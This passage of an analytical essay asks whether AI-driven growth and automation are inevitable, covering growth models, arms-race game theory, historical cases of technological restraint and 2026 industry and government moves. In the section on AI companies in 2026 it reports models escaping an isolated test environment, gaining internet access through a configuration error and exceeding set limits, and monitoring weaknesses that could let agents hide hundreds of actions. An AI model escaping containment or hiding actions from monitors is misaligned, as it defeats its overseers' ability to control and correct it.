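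So human choices ended the trend, although nobody intended that. A defender of inevitability might answer that falling birth rates were as predictable as population growth, because nearly every country that grew rich went through the same change. That may be true, but it replaces one supposed law with another. Someone in 1960 who knew only the first would have wrongly thought that the population had to grow ever faster.

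### An observer in 200 BC

The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in an essay in *Science* in October 2026. He considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law, because social patterns depend on circumstances that change.

In his best example, quoted in Nautilus, someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) gives figures from earlier research that show how this could happen. World population was about 50 million in 1000 BC, 100 million in 500 BC and 150 million in 200 BC. The last doubling had taken about 500 years, whereas each of the three before 1000 BC had taken around a thousand. The simple rule from the previous section adds the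 length of the last doubling to the last year of data, which gives a singular date of about AD 300.

Instead, growth almost stopped. The population was 190 million in both AD 200 and AD 400, and only 265 million in AD 1000. The hyperbola had failed to fit once before, but von Foerster and his co-authors missed this because their data began just after the fast growth ended.

This earlier failure has a second lesson, which is less comfortable for sceptics. The acceleration resumed. People in AD 600 who concluded that population would never again grow quickly would also have been extending a temporary pattern. Birchenall makes this point about current fears of depopulation with a mock forecast of his own. If the whole world shrank at Japan's present rate of 0.77 per cent a year, he writes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (At a steady 0.77 per cent, about two million people would still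 be alive on that day, but the joke works anyway.)

He extends the warning to artificial intelligence. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that he thinks current rates of progress may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable course towards endlessly accelerating growth. This is a good argument against relying on the trend alone, but it gives no way to tell which trends will break, or when. Telling that requires knowing what produces them.

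### The loop between people and ideas

Economists have a more precise version of von Foerster's coalition. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) assumes both that technology limits how many people the world can feed and that more people produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once. A better plough design helps every farm that copies it, even though each plough can work on only one farm at a time.

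In a simplified form, with P for population, A for the level of technology, and c and g constant, the assumptions are

P = c·A

dA/dt = g·P·A

The second equation gives technology a proportional growth rate of g·P. Because population rises in step with technology, it has the same growth rate:

dP/dt = g·P²

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues found. According to DeLong (1998), Kremer calculated that growth remained roughly proportional to population until 1950.

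Kremer also tested the mechanism without extending a curve, by comparing societies that could not have shared technology with one another. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth afterwards. This is modest evidence, because there are few such societies and they differed in many ways besides size. But it supports the claim that people generate ideas, which does not depend on what happened in 2026.

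If the fall in birth rates makes population level off, the first equation no longer holds. The second still does, but g·P is then constant, so technology grows at a constant exponential rate and no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, plots how long world output took to double at different times in history. The doubling time fell for thousands of years, then stopped falling around 1960. His explanation is that societies used to turn wealth into food, food into people, and some of the people into inventors. Industrial societies instead turned wealth into machines such as tractors, which can't invent things.

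But he adds that companies might be able to use the proceeds of growth to buy artificial intelligence that does research. The number of researchers would then rise with A again, and so would the growth rate. He thinks this could happen even if the machines were not much more intelligent than people, as long as more money kept buying more of them. He calls the argument very speculative, credits most of its good ideas to the researcher Paul Christiano, and expects that another bottleneck would eventually appear.

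How well machines would need to replace people to restart the acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that effective research effort rises in proportion to A^s, where s is 1 if machines can do all the work and 0 if extra machines don't help. Suppose also that each advance makes the next one harder, so that the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort divided by A^β. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(s−β), so b = s − β. Growth is hyperbolic if s is larger than β and slows down if s is smaller. With β at 0.5, for example, machines would restart the acceleration if they brought s to 0.8 but not if they brought it to 0.3. The measurements of machine research described earlier are too uncertain to show whether s is larger than β.

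Alexander's chart is weaker evidence than his explanation. He writes that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a medieval Burgundian with modern methods would have predicted infinite output in the early twenty-first century. Birchenall's observer contradicts this, since output in the ancient world rose mainly because population did. The chart also measures time back from 2020. When one reader measured from 2050 and 2100 instead, the recent points moved much closer together, so that a straight line could pass through them. The reader also complained that the chart left out periods when the economy shrank. Alexander replied that a version by Christiano, which plots doubling times against the size of the economy and has no reference date, showed the same pattern. That answers the objection about the reference date, but not the one about missing data.

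### Roodman's near-certain explosion

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to fit a curve of this kind to economic history. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. For most of this period, the estimates are little more than a guess about population multiplied by a subsistence income. The estimate for 10,000 BC is based on about four million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each.

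A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman built a model in which random shocks push output up or down while the growth rate still tends to rise with the size of the economy. He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model it is almost certain. Starting from 10,000 BC, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 100 million. Starting from 2019, the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

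These numbers, which seem to support inevitability, hold only if the model stays true. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the relation between size and growth has permanently changed in a way that rules out an explosion, the chance of no explosion is at least 10 per cent, regardless of the 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure. A forecaster in 1960 who added random shocks to von Foerster's equation might have been just as certain of an explosion in 2026.

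Roodman found signs that the relation has changed before. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict each next point, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all its predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low relative to them. His fitted line implies that output should have grown about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. He does not know whether this is a lasting change or a pause of a century or so.

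Critics have also questioned whether the history is hyperbolic at all. Roodman reads Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) as mainly testing and rejecting the claim that the growth rate was proportional to size, the case b = 1. He replied that an explosion requires only b above 0, and he estimates b at about 0.55 for output. He is right about the mathematics, but the surprises of the nineteenth century also fit a history with a few distinct eras, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. On that reading, the trend can't be used to predict whether or when another era will begin.

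Roodman concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. Every run of his model starts from the same point and follows the same equation, yet output explodes to infinity before 3000 BC in some runs and has not done so by AD 5000 in others. In another version, where the economy depends on natural resources and uses them up, output shoots upwards and then collapses. He takes the infinities as a sign that the range of possible futures is wide, which is nearly the opposite of saying that one future is inevitable.

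### S-curves

Modis, by contrast, argues in his articles against the singularity that anything that grows in competition for limited resources follows an S-curve, and that exponential growth is only the early part of that curve. He objects that Kurzweil's chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve, which must also level off.

The standard S-curve is the logistic equation

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M)

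where M is the ceiling and r the growth rate when x is very small. It is hard to estimate M from the early part of the curve. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and have the same r, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. By the time an exponential would have reached 8, they stand at 7.5 and 7.9. By the time it would have reached 1,024, they stand at 91 and 506. An observer at the first of these times could correctly say that growth will end and still have no idea whether it will end at 100 or 1,000.

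The logistic equation also fits the population record badly. In the equation, the proportional growth rate falls from the beginning, but the growth rate of world population rose from about 0.04 per cent a year in the first millennium to 2.1 per cent in 1968. Von Foerster and colleagues had rejected the equation for human populations because they expected the rate to rise. A long acceleration followed by a levelling-off describes the record better than either curve alone.

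Modis is surely right that growth in a finite world has a limit. But, as Chalmers pointed out about self-improving machines, the limit may be far above human ability.

### A broken link and a possible replacement

The failure of the doomsday equation is strong evidence against relying on a curve by itself. The equation had a better record than most forecasts of technology. It failed because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier numbers.

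It is much weaker evidence against the mechanism. Ediev thinks the close historical fit may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge, even though that feedback could not keep the acceleration going forever. Only the step in which more wealth led to more people clearly stopped working. Whether machines will replace that step depends on what they can do and on whether people keep paying for them.

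Population growth stopped accelerating because couples separately chose to have fewer children. They could do so without any agreement between families, since a couple with two children does not usually lose its livelihood to neighbours with six. Companies and governments that refuse to use machine researchers, however, would face the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes, so stopping an acceleration driven by machines might require competitors to hold back together.

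## Whether societies can hold back a technology that gives an advantage

Vinge (1993) argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He thought each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

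Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They write that governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use, but can't do without it. They add that the real test is whether governments can hold back a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities", because a country gives up little by banning something that has a good substitute.

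Put together, the competitive argument runs as follows:

1. A technology gives whoever has it a large advantage, soon, and nothing else provides that advantage.
2. If its rival refrains, a country does better by building the technology than by refraining too.
3. If its rival builds, a country again does better by building than by refraining.
4. So any country that can build the technology will do so, or will lose ground to those that have.

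The argument requires only that people know the technology is possible and have the means to build it, not that inventions follow a fixed order.

### How the result depends on the payoffs

The table shows the argument for two countries, A and B, using the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B builds |
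|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As before, each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3.

Borretti's objection, that a country has no reason to build something that would destroy it, also applies to smaller harms. If both governments expect a harm worth 2 to fall on whoever builds, building alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and building when the other country also builds is worth −1 instead of 1. Each country is then better off refraining whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty.

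With superintelligent machines, the harm might fall on everyone as soon as anyone built them. A country that refrained while its rival built would get −2, compared with −1 if it built too. Each country would want to do whatever the other did. With these numbers, refraining is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to refrain.

This poses a problem for Vinge's account, in which governments continue developing the technology despite being in deadly fear. Governments have a reason to race if they fear only that a rival will win, but they have a reason to stop if they fear the machine itself and can trust one another.

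Inspection can supply some of that trust. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, without any harm, and each side has a probability q of discovering the other's secret programme early enough to build the technology as well. A country that cheats gets 1 if its rival finds out and 4 if it doesn't, which averages 4 − 3q. That is less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint whenever q is above one-third, so cheating can be worse than restraint on average even if inspectors miss more than half of all violations. But two countries that each expected the other to race would still race. The ethicist Nir Eisikovits, in an article carried by ThePrint, complains that claims of inevitability draw attention away from working with adversaries to limit military AI, and so favour "arms race over arms control".

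The payoff of 0 for refraining alone is also an assumption. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and published research, and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain, and a long slowdown would give Chinese companies more time to make their own advances.

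Vinge's argument is stronger when there are many possible builders. If each of two countries is 90 per cent likely to refrain, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 81 per cent. With ten countries it is 35 per cent. The country that builds the technology will tend to be the one least worried about the danger, so widespread fear may not be enough to prevent it. But this supports only the claim that someone will build the technology. Whether those who refrain then lose depends on the payoffs.

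### The historical cases

Some researchers have collected cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or use a feasible technology that offers some advantage. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis.

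The table applies Barnett and colleagues' test to some of these cases and to the ones they discuss themselves.

| Technology | What happened | Quick, large and irreplaceable advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery, until 1843 | Delayed outside Britain, then spread | Yes |
| Firearms in Japan, from the 1600s to the 1850s | Held back for about 250 years | Yes in war, but Japan was at peace |
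| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | Developed, but most interested countries gave them up | Yes |
| Biological weapons, since 1969 | The United States refused them; the Soviet Union kept a secret programme | Doubtful |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Delayed by a few years | Yes |
| Nuclear power, since 1964 | Refused in some countries, delayed in others | No, it has substitutes |
| Geoengineering, since 1974 | Delayed | Large and quick, but hard for one country to keep |
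| Vaccine challenge trials, since 1974 | Delayed | Large and quick, but hard for one company to keep |
| Human cloning, since 1996 | Refused so far | No, too slow |
| Fossil fuels | Partly redirected to renewable energy | Less so as substitutes got cheaper |

### Keeping a technology from others

Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the late eighteenth century and kept some controls on industrial machinery until 1843. The ban didn't work for long. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build similar machines there from memory. Barnett and colleagues point out that smuggled designs enabled industries to develop elsewhere in Europe too.

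Their other example is encryption. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software by treating it as a munition. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen in. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet. They also mention prosecutions of developers, although the best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended in 1996 without charges.

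Both technologies pass the test, and both are good evidence that a government can't easily keep a useful design to itself. They are weaker evidence about whether governments can hold back a technology together. Britain kept using its machines and the United States kept using its codes, and neither offered to give anything up in return for restraint by others, so other countries had a strong reason to catch up.

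### Weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best example for Barnett and colleagues' argument. They are far more powerful than anything they replaced, and nobody prevented their development. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested them by 1964.

The record since then fits the argument less well. Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa dismantled its own around 1990. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is one reason for this restraint, and alliances are another. Germany and Japan rely on the protection of American weapons as a partial substitute for having their own.

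Argentina and Brazil come closest to matching the payoff table. They were rivals, and both had secret nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons. Since 1991 they have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, and neither has built a bomb. Neither country faced a serious threat of invasion, as a defender of the competitive argument could point out, but this means that the pressure to build a weapon depends on politics as well as on the weapon's power.

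The history of biological weapons shows the danger of relying on restraint that nobody can check. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international ban came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly expanded its programme. Giving up the weapons alone was still not disastrous for the United States, because biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. For the same reasons, biological weapons probably fail Barnett and colleagues' test.

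Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, though this was closer to strict control than to the complete ban that Maas describes. Guns had been decisive in Japan's civil wars, so the rulers were limiting a weapon that had proved its value. The restrictions lasted while Japan was at peace and faced no foreign army with better guns, and ended after American warships arrived in 1853. The case fits well with the argument that competition pushes societies to adopt useful technologies, but it also shows that competitive pressure can be absent for centuries.

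Maas's other military cases are harder to judge. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", radioactive material meant to be scattered over an enemy. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Both weapons would have added little to what a country with ordinary nuclear weapons could already do.

### Civil technologies

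Nuclear power fails the test because it has substitutes, but AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that restricting it has still cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and caused 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. It dates the resistance in the United States from the cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in 1964, in Italy from a referendum in 1987, and in Germany from the 2011 decision to close its reactors. France, by contrast, came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

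Holding back a technology can make it easier to keep holding back. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so reactors stayed expensive and countries had less reason to want them. The technology's advantage shrank partly because people held it back, an effect the competitive argument leaves out by treating a technology's advantage as fixed.

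Geoengineering is a better counterexample, at least in theory. AI Impacts estimates that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, and could take effect within months or years. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. For decades the subject was close to taboo among climate scientists, until the editor of a major journal broke with that norm in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. So the norm was powerful, but a single prominent person could do a lot to weaken it.

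Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts estimates that the delay led to losses of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more. Companies didn't run such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by other methods. Ethics boards expect blame for a trial that goes wrong but little credit for one that goes well, so they tend to be cautious.

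AI Impacts gives the main reason to doubt these examples, which is that the benefits of geoengineering and faster vaccines would have gone to the whole world, and no single country or company could have kept most of them. A technology can be worth trillions to humanity but much less to anyone who could build it. AI is different because companies already charge for it.

Human cloning fails the test because any advantage from it would come too slowly. Barnett and colleagues add, fairly, that it is too recent to count, since it has been feasible for only about one human generation. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and no government has fallen behind by refusing to clone people. But thirty years is also too short to show that restraint will fail, so cloning gives little support to either side.

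### Redirection

Drago thinks people should try to change which technologies are competitive, rather than just ban the ones they dislike. His main example is subsidised renewable energy. In 1990, a country that gave up coal and oil would have had few affordable replacements. Today it would have more, partly because of the subsidies. So whether a technology is "irreplaceable" can depend on what people funded earlier.

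The example has limits. Cheap substitutes have not stopped the world from burning enormous amounts of coal. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel also does the same work as one from a coal plant, whereas an employer still has to pay wages when an AI system assists a worker rather than replaces them.

Drago replies that workers would pay for tools that kept them employable, which would create a large market for AI that assists people. He admits that this market would shrink as people lost their incomes, so he thinks the redirection has to happen early. The plan is reasonable, but it doesn't yet address the claim that full automation would be cheaper.

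### How far the cases reach

The historical record may understate how often societies hold back a technology. Maas points out that people easily remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while a technology that was never built gets little attention. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked.

Counting every technology that lost out as an example of restraint would make restraint look far more common than it is. Maas lists electric cars as an example. In the 1900s they had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, and Maas attributes their decline to the more masculine image of petrol cars and the appeal of touring. But batteries were heavy and gave a short range, so drivers had a practical reason to prefer petrol.

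Barnett and colleagues are right that no case in the table shows all countries permanently refusing a technology that was quick, large and irreplaceable. But few cases clearly pass their test, and one of them, nuclear weapons, shows that many countries can refrain for decades without losing their independence or wealth.

That level of success might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, but AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an AI agreement that left nine countries outside its limits or exempt from them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would have failed.

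AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas mentions technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way, whereas each new AI model can be sold. AI may be harder to inspect too. A nuclear power station is obvious long before it is finished, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

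### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The competitive argument predicts this kind of retreat.

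In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. They wrote that the world lacked such tools, and that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. People who were building the technology were thus saying that they might need a way to reach the outcome in the payoff table where both sides refrain.

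OpenAI then stopped some of its work voluntarily. In August it paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped from its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI paused again in September after another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

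These decisions show that a leading company can pause even in a close race. But OpenAI was dealing with failures in its own systems, which could have harmed the company. It is easier to act on that kind of danger than on one that falls mostly on other people.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed to competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown.

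At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial delay. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and related work. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make its successors more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

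The delay may have hurt Anthropic, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

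Independent inspection is at an early stage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs.

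Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as calling a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If safety work takes as long as he thinks, delays of a few weeks are much too short, and only joint restraint would be enough.

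### What the governments did

The United States and China began to talk about AI in the same months. In September they agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

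Warnings and shared tests could make a future agreement easier to check, but neither requires anyone to slow down, which Trump has refused to do. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

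According to Bessent, the two presidents did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The agreement restricts one use of AI rather than its development, and Bessent described no way to verify it. Washington was also tightening its controls on exports of advanced chips to China at the time. Those controls, like Britain's ban on exporting machinery, are meant to keep an advantage.

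Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this because their rule allows for delays, and their critics can accept it because neither government has yet offered the other a limit on development that both could check. By early December 2026, individual companies had shown they could delay their own work by days or weeks, but nobody had tested whether rivals could hold back together for years.

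## What would follow for action if the outcome were fixed

If competitors can never hold back together, some technologies may be coming whatever anyone does, and trying to prevent them can seem pointless. People were making this kind of inference more than two thousand years ago. Cicero, in *On Fate*, reports a version that philosophers named the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything:

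1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate but rejected the argument that action is therefore pointless. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. His example of a simple fact was that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. A complex fact includes the events that bring it about. Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because wrestling takes two people. Similarly, if a patient is fated to recover because a doctor treats her, she is also fated to call the doctor.

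The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply exactly right, though it adds that fatalism might make deliberation irrational for some other reason. Carneades, a later philosopher, attacked fate itself instead. According to Cicero, he argued that if earlier causes fixed everything, nothing would be in our power, but something is in our power, so earlier causes don't fix everything. His objection concerns whether the patient is free to call the doctor and doesn't address whether doctors help.

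The same argument can be made about technology:

1. If machines are going to replace all workers, they will do so whether or not anyone opposes it.
2. If they are not, they won't, whether or not anyone opposes it.
3. Either they are or they are not.
4. So there is no point in opposing it.

Chrysippus's reply applies here too. Perhaps people's opposition will be the reason machines do not replace all workers. The argument also proves too much, since replacing "opposes" with "works on" would make building the machines equally pointless.

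Barnett and colleagues have a better argument for step 1, which is that competition will defeat any opposition. In Chrysippus's terms, they treat full automation as a simple fact. But it can't be independent of what everybody does, because somebody has to build the machines, just as somebody has to wrestle Milo. It could be independent of what any one person does, since the machines might arrive even if one engineer stayed at home. Each person may therefore be unable to prevent automation alone, even if people could prevent it together.

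### From "inevitable" to "faster"

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. They also accept that bans can delay it. So they think that full automation will come eventually, but that people can make it come sooner or later.

If the outcome is fixed, the remaining choice is between sooner and later, and inevitability is no reason to prefer either. Suppose someone would like full automation never to happen, but would rather have it in fifty years than in ten. If she becomes convinced that it is inevitable, she loses her first choice but still prefers fifty years to ten.

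Recommending that people hasten automation requires the further claim that sooner is better. Barnett and colleagues argue for this separately. They expect great material abundance, and medical cures that could add many years to the lives of billions of people alive today. The recommendation depends almost entirely on this claim, because it would be a reason to speed up automation even if people could stop it, whereas the fact that automation is coming is not in itself a reason to speed it up.

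About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If the machines prevented every death from the day they arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, a year's delay would mean that 60 million people died who could have been saved. But if people could use that year to lower the risk of human extinction by 0.7 percentage points, the delay would save as many lives on average as were lost. On this rough calculation, anyone who expects a larger reduction in risk should prefer to wait.

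Drago adds that Matthew Barnett himself has predicted serious harm. In 2025 Barnett estimated that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, charity and government support, since governments already redistribute income on a huge scale. Drago replies that governments look after citizens partly because they need citizens' work and fear their opposition, and that machines could remove both reasons.

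### What could still be open

Even if full automation were certain to arrive, people might still affect when it comes, in what order its parts come, and who controls it.

Even if the outcome were fixed, its date would matter a great deal to people alive at the time. A ten-year delay can let a 55-year-old worker retire from her job instead of losing it. Whether the delay helps anyone younger depends mostly on what people do in those ten years, such as designing a tax system that doesn't rely on wages.

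The order in which technologies arrive can change even if all of them are certain to arrive. Suppose a tool for breaking into computers is ten years away, and a tool for repairing the flaws it exploits is twelve years away. If extra funding brings the repair tool forward by three years, it arrives first. Drago calls this differential technological development. One of his examples is the Apollo programme, in which the American government paid for technologies that markets might not have produced for decades. This example shows only that a government can bring a technology forward. The order matters more if the gap could let one group seize permanent power than if it only allows two years of break-ins, which are bad but temporary.

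On control, Drago compares automated economies to countries that depend on oil. A government funded by oil needs its citizens less. He writes that Mechanize cites Qatar as a success, and objects that many other oil states have fared badly. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, has shared the proceeds widely, so it may matter whether good institutions come before the wealth. Drago wants people to own the equipment that AI runs on and to have AI systems that act only for them. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing such systems, so he, like Mechanize, stands to gain from persuading readers.

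### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who work on a technology they consider dangerous often say that somebody else would build it if they stopped. Suppose three companies are independently building the same machine. Company A would finish in 60 months, B in 61 and C in 72.

| Who withdraws | When the machine is finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 60 | None |
| A | Month 61 | 1 month |
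| B | Month 60 | None |
| A and B | Month 72 | 12 months |
| A, B and C | Never, unless another company starts | Unlimited |

The people at A are right that someone else will build the machine, but if they withdrew, it would arrive a month later. By carrying on, A does a month's worth of harm if an earlier arrival is harmful, or a month's worth of good if it is beneficial. On the favourable assumption used above, getting the machine a month earlier would save about five million lives.

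B's withdrawal makes no difference if A carries on, but delays the machine by eleven months if A has already left. The delays caused by A, B and C each withdrawing alone add up to one month, but if all three withdraw, nobody builds the machine, so companies can be replaceable individually without being replaceable as a group.

Real companies affect each other's progress. If B and C learn from A's research, as Chinese AI companies do from American ones, A's withdrawal slows them down too, and the delay is longer than a month. If A's engineers and investors move to B, the delay is shorter and may disappear.

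How much one engineer's leaving would delay a technology depends on how much better they are than the person the company would hire instead. Drago thinks this difference is large for the best AI researchers. He writes that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added another 500 million. A company would hardly offer that much to someone it could easily replace, although Meta may also have wanted to keep him away from its rivals. Most engineers are much easier to replace, and their leaving might cause a delay of hours or days.

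These calculations measure effects, not blame. A thief who takes a bicycle that another thief would have taken five minutes later has still stolen it. Chrysippus believed in both fate and responsibility, and Aulus Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* that he had no patience with wrongdoers who used fate as an excuse. Drago takes the same view of people who blame incentives for what they do. Someone who thinks that only effects matter can disagree, but the month should then matter to her because it is an effect.

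### How the claim can help to make itself true

People's beliefs about a technology can affect whether they build it. Suppose a new kind of chip is worth making only if at least six of ten suppliers invest in new machinery. If each supplier expects the others to invest, they all do, and the chip succeeds. The same chip, with the same engineering, fails if each supplier expects the others to hold back, because then nobody invests.

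In *Promising technology*, a thesis whose cases include the worldwide race for high-definition television, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. Once enough people have promised a technology, others come under pressure to deliver it. Funders can have a similar effect. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) writes that venture capitalists like pitches that treat the outcome as certain, and so does the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. She also sees a benefit in this confidence. Studies of NASA describe teams that project their work into a definite future, which helps them cooperate while their funding is uncertain.

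Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* cites an analysis of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. The researchers who did the analysis expected this to reinforce itself, because governments want returns on what they have invested and have to keep the promises they have made. But policy documents show only what governments wrote, and a government might have spent as much on AI without thinking it inevitable.

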